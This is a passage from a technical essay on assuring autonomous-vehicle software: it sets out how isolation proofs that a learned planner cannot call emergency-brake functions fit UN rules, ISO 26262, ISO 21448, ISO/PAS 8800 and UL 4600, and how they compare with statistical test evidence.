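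The manufacturer must also submit a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. The proposed guidance lets manufacturers choose how to make that comparison, as long as they explain their method. An isolation proof contributes little to the comparison, since a planner that cannot reach the emergency brake may still drive less safely than such a driver.

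Evidence for the safety case comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulations must meet credibility criteria because an inaccurate simulator can produce misleading results. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of changes proposed to the GTR two weeks before the vote, lists a new requirement to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain.

This duty could help with the logging example. If the documentation states that the toolchain restarts the software for each short scenario, an assessor could ask about faults that take longer to appear. The rules also provide for track tests that check the manufacturer's evidence on a real vehicle, but a short test would miss the callback too.

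Manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles after sale. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications among the events to report. Manufacturers must submit follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and safety data every year. A disabled emergency brake could go unnoticed in these reports for a long time, because the car would perform fewer emergency manoeuvres and, until it crashes, its record might look better than a working car's.

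Each vehicle must also carry a data recorder. The late changes to the GTR require images from seven seconds before a recorded event to seven seconds after it. In the logging example, the images would show the car failing to brake, but the message that disabled the brake could have come minutes earlier, so investigators would need a record of every call to `suppress_brake()`.

Regulators are also looking for warning signs that precede a crash. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on such indicators, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because this kind of indicator describes the traffic around the car, it would not reveal that the emergency function had been off for the whole journey. Engineers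 would have to monitor that separately.

### Disclosure of redundancy and fallback

According to the same list of late changes, manufacturers must describe how the system responds to failures. The description covers fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems and the removal of automated driving functions.

A description of redundancy is much weaker than a proof of independence. In the logging example, the manufacturer could truthfully describe an emergency brake with its own radar and its own code. The description would omit the callback because the people writing it would not know it existed. An assessor could ask how the manufacturer knows the planner cannot switch the brake off, and an isolation proof would be part of the answer.

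The fallback must bring the vehicle to what the rules call a mitigated risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed wording under which the vehicle should come to a full stop with its parking brake on. Under the rules, the manufacturer decides how the vehicle gets there. A European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) encourages manufacturers to justify which scenarios they chose for testing the fallback response, and how many. A good justification would account for the traffic and how long the software had been running.

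### Whether regulators want only tests

In March 2026, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted the UN rules, told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the session report. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that the GTR does not set a single performance figure for every vehicle to meet.

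Tests remain compulsory, so a manufacturer could not submit a proof in their place. But it can include other evidence in the safety case, and a mathematical argument about the software is an obvious candidate.

It is less clear how an authority would judge that argument. According to a British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), some requirements in No. 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and some assessment instructions have no matching requirement. The manufacturer and the authority may therefore have to agree case by case on what evidence is enough, and the authority's staff may know very little about points-to analysis.

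### Software structure in the rules and the guidance

The published summaries of the two texts do not mention static analysis or separation of the planner from the emergency function. The full texts may address them, but the topics listed in the summaries show what the drafters focused on. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers system descriptions, performance in failure situations, simulation credibility and confirmatory testing, among other topics.

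An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, requires more detail about the software. The manufacturer must outline the software architecture and identify the design methods and tools it used. Under a rule of this kind, an isolation proof would accompany the architecture diagram as evidence that components drawn as separate are separate in the software.

The guidance for the new rules will not make static analysis compulsory. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), it is meant to explain the requirements without adding obligations, and the forum was due to consider adopting it in March 2027. The guidance could still name static analysis as one acceptable kind of evidence, which would probably matter more to a manufacturer than general encouragement to be rigorous.

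Regulators have only begun to consider end-to-end planners as a separate problem. In October 2026, Japan proposed a three-step process to identify the issues, discuss whether such systems need their own requirements and then amend the rules. Its paper focuses on the difficulty of seeing why the network made a decision, reproducing that decision and finding the root cause of an accident. A valid proof that the planner cannot call emergency functions would not explain the network's decisions, but it would shorten one part of an investigation. If an emergency brake failed to act, investigators could rule out a call from the planner as the cause.

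Another proposal would make the proof harder to produce. Britain and its vehicle approval agency have considered letting a supplier get approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle. They acknowledge in their paper that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Without the supplier's code, the vehicle manufacturer would have to make cautious assumptions about that code in its call-graph search.

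### No learning on the road

The UN framework assumes that the vehicle does not learn while it drives. (Sandhu and colleagues label this a prohibition in their heading but describe it as an assumption.) According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a UN discussion paper on AI in vehicles, retraining happens outside the vehicle and creates a new version of the system, which the manufacturer must validate and assess again before releasing it as a controlled software update.

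This suits static analysis, which needs a fixed program. If the car trained its own network, the analysis would also have to cover the training code.

In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested supervising AI through a company's management processes, partly to avoid a new approval for each model update. If regulators did this, evidence that remains valid after retraining would become more valuable. An isolation proof remains valid if the surrounding code is unchanged.

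### The position in four jurisdictions

**European Union.** The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 already governs fully automated vehicles. It includes criteria for judging whether a manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks, and for judging its validation results, especially from simulation. An isolation proof would belong with the safety concept. An amendment has since revised several of the regulation's definitions, including that of automated valet parking. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to bring No. 185 into its approval system soon.

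**United States.** Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which NHTSA is adapting to cars without manual controls. For example, it has proposed exempting such cars from the requirement to display the selected gear. In July 2026, it invited comments on new voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases. The comment period runs until July 2027. Voluntary guidance would not oblige anyone to submit a safety case, let alone a proof. California also requires permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles to test automated vehicles on public roads and to deploy them.

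**Britain.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines type approval, a separate authorisation to drive without a human, and regulation in use, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). In 2026, the government was still consulting on the safety principles the Act requires. Its *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* explains that type approval will check vehicles against the UN regulation, including a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. Britain's published plans therefore leave room for an isolation proof more explicitly than those of the other three jurisdictions.

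**China.** China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. The proposed UN guidance refers to China's functional-safety standard, GB/T 34590. That standard corresponds to ISO 26262, so evidence of freedom from interference prepared for one should be largely reusable for the other.

### ISO 26262 and components with different ratings

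ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the people involved could avoid it. The rating is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). A rating of QM ("quality management"), below A, means that the company's ordinary quality processes are enough. A component takes on the rating of the safety requirements it must meet.

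Suppose the emergency function is rated ASIL C, the planner is rated QM, and both are parts of one program. By default, the team must develop the whole program, including the planner, to ASIL C. The standard's coexistence criteria allow the team to keep the planner at QM by showing that the planner cannot interfere with the emergency function.

An isolation proof fits most naturally here. It would go into the file as evidence that the planner does not interfere through function calls, alongside separate evidence about memory, timing and messages. The saving could be large, because developing a planner's entire inference code to ASIL C would be very expensive.

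The criteria apply to every module in the program. `reset_monitor()` calls `suppress_brake()` on purpose, so nobody could show that the diagnostics module is unable to interfere. The team would have to develop that whole module to ASIL C, or move `reset_monitor()` into a small separate module and develop only that one to ASIL C. The logging library could stay at QM if its callbacks could not reach the brake and the other routes were closed.

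ISO 26262 uses the term "dependent failures" for both failures that spread between components and common-cause failures. Some designs need protection from both. A team may split an ASIL D requirement between two components, for instance by giving each of them ASIL B, but only if the components are sufficiently independent. An isolation proof would be one part of the analysis of their independence. The team would still have to examine everything the two components share, including the camera and the clock.

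The standard also recommends methods for checking the code. For individual software units, it rates the static ones as follows, where ++ means highly recommended, + recommended, and o no recommendation for or against:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static code analysis | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Control-flow analysis | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Data-flow analysis | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Abstract interpretation | + | + | + | + |
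| Formal verification | o | o | + | + |

Abstract interpretation computes an approximation of everything a program could do, and the approximation is usually designed to be sound. A call-graph search is a kind of control-flow analysis. Capability types would count mainly as enforcement of strong typing, which the standard highly recommends at every level.

The recommendations name methods but don't specify how strong the result has to be. A team could run a control-flow tool that silently drops unresolved calls, file a clean report and mark the method as applied, just as a team with a sound graph and a reviewed list of exemptions could, although the second team has shown far more. To get credit for its stronger result, the second team has to state the property it proved and the assumptions behind it, and show how far it can rely on the tool.

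### AI components rated as not safety-relevant

QM, the lowest rating, depends on an argument that the component cannot cause a hazard or that something else will prevent the harm. For a learned planner, the argument is usually that the emergency function will brake in time, whatever path the planner proposes.

The weakness is that braking cannot correct every error. If the planner brakes hard on an empty motorway, a lorry behind may hit the car, and an emergency function that can only brake harder cannot prevent this. The planner might also steer gently into the next lane, where a motorcycle is approaching from behind, outside the view of a forward-facing radar. In both cases, a component rated as not safety-relevant can cause a crash even though the isolation proof holds and the emergency function works correctly.

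A component can also become safety-relevant after it has been rated. Suppose a small network estimates how slippery the road is, and the car uses the estimate only to adjust the throttle for comfort. The team reasonably rates the network QM. A year later, another team uses the estimate in the arbiter's calculation of stopping distance. If the network classifies a wet road as dry, the arbiter's calculation uses a deceleration of 6 m/s² when the car can manage only 4, and the arbiter may trigger braking too late. No chain of calls leads from the network's code to a protected function, because the estimate reaches the arbiter as data.

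Engineers therefore have to justify the rating by what the vehicle could do if the component gave its worst output, and check the rating again whenever another component starts to use that output. Call isolation cannot justify a QM rating by itself, because it shows only that the planner does not switch off the emergency function. The team still has to list the planner's possible errors and find those that the emergency function cannot correct. For each of these, the planner needs a higher rating or the vehicle needs another safeguard.

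### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that occur without a malfunction. For example, a camera that works as specified may fail to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. In the standard's terms, this weakness is a functional insufficiency, and the circumstances that expose it are a triggering condition.

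Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the known hazardous ones by improving the design or restricting where the system may drive. They then search for the unknown hazardous ones, mostly through simulation and driving, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The logging fault, a callback that suppresses the brake, is a software mistake, so it falls under ISO 26262 rather than ISO 21448. Uber's crash in Tempe fits ISO 21448 more closely, because the one-second delay before braking was part of the design.

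If a SOTIF analysis relies on the emergency brake to protect pedestrians the planner overlooks, an isolation proof supports the assumption that the brake is enabled when the planner makes that error. The proof does not show whether the brake's own sensors would detect the pedestrian, and most of the work under ISO 21448 concerns questions of that kind.

### ISO/PAS 8800 on AI

ISO/PAS 8800 appeared in December 2024 and adapts the two earlier standards to AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers how to derive safety requirements for an AI system, choose and manage training data, test the trained model, and assemble the results into an assurance argument. It also covers monitoring after release.

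According to the specification, the design around a model can reduce the risk from the model's errors. For example, conventional code might check each output or provide a fallback. An isolation proof would support the part of the assurance argument that depends on such a safeguard by showing that the AI system's code cannot call the functions that turn the safeguard off.

For the proof, the boundary of the AI system should enclose the whole learned planner, including the decoder, the inference library and the logging calls. An engineer who draws it around the network alone might conclude that isolation holds trivially, because the network makes no calls, and might leave the other components unanalysed.

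The proof would not address most of what ISO/PAS 8800 covers. For example, it gives no evidence that the training data contained enough cyclists at night, or that the network will handle a road layout it has never encountered.

### UL 4600 and the structure of a safety case

UL 4600 is an American standard, first published in 2020, for evaluating the safety of autonomous products. The manufacturer writes a safety case, and the standard lists many hazards, pitfalls and kinds of evidence that the case has to address. An independent assessor then looks for gaps in the case. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a design. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving systems (ISO, 2025), describes a layered structure for the safety case.

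An isolation proof would occupy one branch of such a case:

```
Claim: no planner fault disables or delays the emergency function
  through a function call    <- isolation proof
  by overwriting memory      <- memory protection, fault injection
  by using shared resources  <- worst-case timing measurements
  through its messages       <- proof or tests of the checker

Assumptions behind the isolation proof:
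  the list of protected functions is complete
  every exemption from the analysis is correct
  the vehicle runs the same files that the engineers analysed
```

A case written this way shows an assessor what would invalidate the claim. The first assumption deserves the most scrutiny because the tool cannot check it. The assessor could pick a way to weaken the brake, such as changing its threshold, and check that the corresponding function is on the list.

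UL 4600 also calls for manufacturers to track safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold on the road. Engineers could instrument every protected function to record which module called it. A single call that began in the planner would show that the proof or one of its assumptions was wrong, possibly before anyone needed the brake. In the logging example, such a record would appear within seven minutes of the first drive.

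## How an isolation proof compares with test results

To support the claim that the planner never calls a protected function, a manufacturer could present a call-graph proof, a record of tests in which no such call occurred, or both. The proof covers every execution of a model of the program. The tests cover relatively few executions, but they run the real program on the real vehicle, including everything the model leaves out.

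### A path that runs once in ten million cycles

Suppose the logging library runs its callback only when the disk rejects a write, instead of every time the buffer fills. The callback is still `reset_monitor()`, and the disk rejects a write on one planning cycle in ten million. If the cycles are independent, the chance that 100,000 test cycles trigger the callback at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{100{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

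That test takes just under three hours at ten cycles a second. Engineers would need about 30 million cycles, or 35 days of continuous driving, for a 95% chance of triggering the callback. But a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would trigger it about 360 times a day.

A sound call graph contains the edge from `flush()` to `reset_monitor()` however rarely the program makes that call, so the first search finds the path. The search doesn't show how often a path runs, or whether it runs at all, so an engineer still has to judge how urgent the problem is.

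A clean result from the 100,000 test cycles is almost no evidence that the planner is isolated. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for writing safety cases, requires evidence to distinguish a claim from its negation. The result of this test would be clean every time if the planner were isolated, and 99% of the time if it were not.

### A late brake command

Suppose the engineers have removed the callback and the isolation proof is valid. The emergency function normally sends its brake command 20 milliseconds after an obstacle appears. At a crowded junction, the planner's network reads so much data from shared memory that the function sends the command after 220 milliseconds instead. At 15 m/s, the extra 200 milliseconds means the car travels three metres further before it starts to brake.

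The planner has made no forbidden call, and a call graph contains no timing information. A single drive through the junction could reveal the delay if the engineers measure it.

Static analysis tools can also calculate upper limits on running time, but they need an accurate model of the processor and its memory. Such a model is hard to build when the processor cores share memory with a graphics processor, and a conservative limit may be too high to be useful. Measurements on the real computer will therefore probably remain the main evidence about timing.

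### How many failure-free trials are enough

If a failure has probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on *p*:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If the probability were any higher, that many trials would all pass less than 5% of the time. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials.

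The result depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Three million planning cycles take only 83 hours, but at a probability of one in a million per cycle, the planner would still suppress the brake every 28 hours on average. A car that drives for 5,000 hours over its lifetime runs 180 million cycles. To show that the planner calls a protected function at most once per lifetime on average, engineers would need 540 million cycles without such a call, or 15,000 hours of driving.

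Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* applies the same formula to miles. At the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the formula gives the 275 million failure-free miles that Jackson and colleagues cite. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until it had caused about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injuries are far more common, so comparing injury rates would take only a few million failure-free miles.

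Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software in general, including fault-tolerant software.

The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, which is close to the 275-million-mile mark. It also reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers. This is strong evidence about the service as a whole, but Waymo collected it after putting the cars on the road and describes it as retrospective validation. The company relies on its safety case to decide whether a system is ready.

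### Trials that do not represent the road

The 3/*n* formula assumes independent trials of a single program, under the conditions in which it will be used. Vehicle tests rarely satisfy these assumptions.

The original logging fault, in which the buffer fills after 4,096 cycles, shows how wrong it can be to assume that cycles are independent. A suite of 167 one-minute scenarios contains about 100,000 cycles. If each cycle had an independent 1 in 4,096 chance of filling the buffer, the chance of missing the callback would be about one in 40 billion. But the suite always misses it, because restarts between scenarios empty the buffer before it can fill.

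Failures can also cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a sudden change in driving conditions that leads an autonomous vehicle to make one mistake after another. In some cases it analyses, a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. A long run without failures might only mean that successes come in streaks, whereas isolated failures are evidence against streaks.

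After each software update, the old trials may no longer count as evidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used models of changing reliability to study 51 months of Waymo's road tests because the company had updated its software during that time. Other methods carry over confidence from an older version, but some of them assume that the new version is at least as good, and a new callback might make that assumption false.

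Test results also depend on the mix of scenarios. Suppose the emergency function fails in 1 of every 1,000 emergencies in heavy rain, and never in other weather. If 5% of real emergencies happen in heavy rain, the overall failure probability is 5 in 100,000. But if only 0.5% of the tests simulate heavy rain, engineers who run 100,000 tests have a 61% chance of seeing no failures. They would then report an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, which is lower than the true value.

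Even a representative test can produce a log with too little information. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" wouldn't rule out four missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that even engineers who try to use such logs cautiously may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. More detailed logs also require judgement, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the car needed to brake. Engineers have to work out what would have happened if it hadn't.

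### Doubt about the proof's assumptions

A proof of call isolation is not certain either, because one of its assumptions may be false. Let *V* mean that the program violates call isolation, and *A* that all the proof's assumptions hold. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply a standard rule of probability to arguments that may be flawed:

$$P(V) = P(V \mid A)\,P(A) + P(V \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A) \;\le\; P(V \mid A) + P(\neg A).$$

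If an isolation proof is valid, the chance of a violation is at most the chance that one of its assumptions is false. If engineers see a 1% chance that the call graph is missing a call and have no other doubts about the proof or its assumptions, the chance of a violation is at most 1%. Ordinary static analysis tools miss calls so often that a 1% estimate would be reasonable only for a team that bans or flags every construct its tool cannot follow.

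Adding a 0.5% chance that the list of protected functions is incomplete and a 0.1% chance that an exemption is wrong to the 1% chance of a missed call raises the limit to 1.6%. This sum is a valid upper limit even if the doubts are related, but it may be much too high, because a missed call matters only if it completes a path from the planner to a protected function. If one missed call in 20 would do so, missed calls contribute only 0.05%.

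Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is flawed, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. By the same reasoning, a team that sees a 1% chance that its call graph is missing calls gains almost nothing by making the graph search more reliable, and should work on the missed calls instead.

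A second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If a call-graph search and a capability-type check each had a 1% chance of missing a path, and their errors were independent, the chance that both missed it would be one in 10,000. But a buffer overflow or a forgotten protected function could make both miss a path, so the real chance would be higher.

This 1% is a different kind of number from a failure rate. It is the chance that the program contains a fault at all, and every car that runs the program shares the fault or is free of it. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose a theory of certification based on this distinction. Let *p_nf* be the probability that the software has no fault, and *p_F* the probability that faulty software fails on each demand. The chance of surviving *n* independent demands is

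$$p_{nf} + (1 - p_{nf})(1 - p_F)^n.$$

The first term does not shrink as *n* grows. Suppose *p_nf* is 99% and a faulty program would call a protected function on one cycle in ten million. Over the 180 million cycles of a car's life, the second term almost vanishes, but the first still gives a 99% chance that no violation occurs. By comparison, a bound of one in a million per cycle, based on three million clean test cycles, would allow 180 violations in the same lifetime. Rushby and colleagues offered their theory to explain why certification works in aviation, and proposed experiments to test it.

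Tests can reduce the remaining 1% doubt, but how much depends on how often the fault would occur. If a path the analysis missed runs once in ten million cycles, 100,000 cycles without a fault lower the doubt only from 1% to 0.99%, while 30 million lower it to about 0.05%. Rushby and colleagues suggest building confidence in stages. A small fleet operates for, say, six months, and its record then supports releasing a larger one.

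Confidence in a car's safety gained before road testing can also reduce the number of test miles needed. In one example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), it cuts the required fatality-free distance from 275 million to 69 million miles. An isolation proof could not justify such a large reduction by itself, because most of the ways a car can kill someone do not involve a call to a protected function.

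The 1% is easier to accept when the emergency function is a second line of defence. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses systems like the one at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where a simple hard-wired shutdown system backs up a complex one with about 100,000 lines of code. Engineers can multiply the complex system's failure rate by the chance that the simple system has any fault. They cannot simply multiply the two systems' failure rates, because both may fail in the same difficult situations.

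If the planner mishandles one dangerous situation in 1,000 and the emergency function has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the chance that both fail in a given dangerous situation is at most one in 100,000. An emergency function that the planner can switch off counts as faulty, so engineers must establish call isolation, among other things, before they can use the 1% figure.

All these percentages are judgements that nobody can measure directly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) argues that such estimates are useful for comparison even if their absolute values are unreliable. A team that estimates 1% for missed calls and 0.1% for wrong exemptions can at least see that missed calls are the problem to work on.

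### Tests that attack the assumptions

Instead of driving more miles and waiting for a violation, engineers can design tests that try to make the proof's assumptions fail.

In fault injection, testers cause a fault on purpose and observe the result. In the rare-path example, they would make the disk reject a write, so the callback would run on the first attempt instead of after days of driving. The call graph helps them choose which faults to inject, because it lists the error-handling code that the planner can reach.

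| Assumption | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The graph contains every call | Record calls during drives and injected faults | A recorded call is missing from the graph |
| The planner cannot overwrite a stored callback | Make the planner write outside its own memory | The write succeeds |
| The list of protected functions is complete | Call unlisted functions with extreme values, then drive at a dummy on a test track | The car brakes late or not at all |
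| The vehicle runs the files that the engineers analysed | Change one line of `logger.conf` | The planner starts anyway |

The team checks the graph by adding code that records each call as the car drives. In the configuration-file version of the logging fault, the record would contain a call from `flush()` to `reset_monitor()` that the graph lacks.

Such a comparison can reveal a dangerous gap even if the dangerous path never runs. An analyser that can't follow one function chosen by name in a configuration file probably can't follow others, and some of those calls will be harmless and run often. Rafieian and colleagues' Java results support this. For each tool, a single cause accounted for 22% to 34% of the missed calls they grouped by cause, and the three most common causes for almost half. Many other causes produced only a few missed calls each, so a short drive could easily fail to reveal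 them.

Engineers use overload tests to find late brake commands. They replay the densest traffic they have recorded, fill the message queues and the disk, and let the computer heat up. They then measure the time from an obstacle's appearance in the sensor data to the brake command, and report the longest delay because an average would hide it. They should run these tests without the call recorder, which slows the program and changes its timing.

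Some checks can continue after the car is sold. Fulton and Platzer describe monitors that compare each step of a vehicle's motion with the mathematical model used in the safety proof. If the brakes slow the car less than the model allows, the monitor can detect that the proof no longer applies.

### A worked safety-case argument

The following argument could form part of the safety case that the UN rules require. All the figures are invented.

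```
CLAIM
  In release 7.2, planner code never calls a protected function,
  either directly or through other functions.

The isolation proof assumes that the call graph contains every call that planner code can lead to (A1), that the list of 14 protected functions is complete (A2), that the planner cannot overwrite code or stored callbacks (A3), and that the vehicle runs the files that the engineers analysed (A4).

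PROOF
  A search from all 1,130 planner functions reached 4,212 functions.
  None is protected, and none contains an unresolved call.

In test T1 (for A1), 400 hours of driving and 61 injected faults produced no call that is missing from the call graph. In T2 (for A2), a separate team tried to weaken the brake through unlisted functions and found one, which is now on the list. In T3 (for A3), the memory protection unit blocked 200 stray writes. In T4 (for A4), the planner stayed off after each of 12 file changes.

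DOUBTS LEFT OVER
  D1  A call may occur only in conditions that no test produced.
  D2  The team in T2 may have overlooked another function.
  D3  The graphics processor may write to memory that the
      memory protection unit does not guard.
```

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement, evidence as something that establishes facts, and an argument as the reasoning that connects them. It counts formal methods as one of seven families of evidence. For the planner, the proof connects the assumptions to the claim, and each test supports one assumption. After T2, the engineers had to repeat the search with 14 protected functions instead of 13.

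The doubts are recorded so that an assessor can challenge them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that counts how many of the recorded doubts a team has resolved. If this team had raised seven doubts and resolved four, its score would be "four out of seven", which is not a 57% probability that the claim is true. The count also gives every doubt the same weight, even though D3 could defeat the whole claim. The manufacturer might reasonably move the emergency function to a separate processor instead of accepting D3. Somebody with the authority to delay the release has to accept any doubts that remain.

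The argument applies only to release 7.2. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) say that safety cases for autonomous systems must change along with the system and the evidence. For release 7.3, the team would have to repeat the search and check which test results still apply.

### False confidence and familiar scenarios

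One objection to proofs is that people trust them too much. Rafieian and colleagues warn that users of an incomplete call graph may wrongly believe their program is free of certain faults. Mathematical arguments about software have failed before. Ord and colleagues mention a search routine in Java's standard library that contained an undetected error for nine years. The error appeared only with very large lists, when the sum of two numbers became too big to store. A well-known programming textbook had argued that the same algorithm was correct, but the argument relied on numbers being able to grow without limit.

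The best reply to this objection is to publish the assumptions with the proof and pay people to attack them. Troubitsyna and colleagues say the results of static analysis and other formal methods always depend on context, and a safety case can record that context. If nobody attacks the assumptions, the objection is serious, because repeating an unsound analysis gives the same wrong answer each time.

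If developers know the test scenarios, they tend to adjust the software until it passes them. Suppose a brake command arrives late in one of 500 standard scenarios, and the developers fix the delay by simplifying the planner's work at the junction in that scenario. The software now passes the suite, but the car may still brake late at other busy junctions. The 3/*n* formula does not apply to such a suite, because the developers adjusted the software to fit the scenarios.

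Engineers can make tests harder to game by keeping some scenarios secret, drawing new ones from recent driving for each release, and letting a separate team choose the faults to inject. A proof gives developers no scenarios to learn, but they can still game it. A programmer could exempt a flagged call, or replace it with a shared variable that another module reads, and the analysis would miss the planner's path to the emergency function. Reviewers should therefore examine every new exemption as carefully as a failed test.

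### Which tests a proof could reduce

An isolation proof cannot reduce the testing needed for the brakes, sensors, timing, memory protection or messages. It also barely changes the distance a fleet must drive to measure its crash rate. Fulton and Platzer argue that verification reduces the need for testing by ruling out whole classes of errors, but an isolation proof rules out only one narrow class, calls from the planner to emergency safety functions.

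Within that class, a proof could replace most of the 15,000 hours of driving that engineers would otherwise need just to show that the planner rarely calls a protected function. They could keep a few hundred hours for comparing recorded calls with the graph, and use the rest to look for faults that only tests can find.

The proof remains valid when developers retrain only the network, so the team would not have to repeat its isolation tests. The team would still have to repeat the overload tests if the new network is larger, because it may use more memory bandwidth and delay the brake command.
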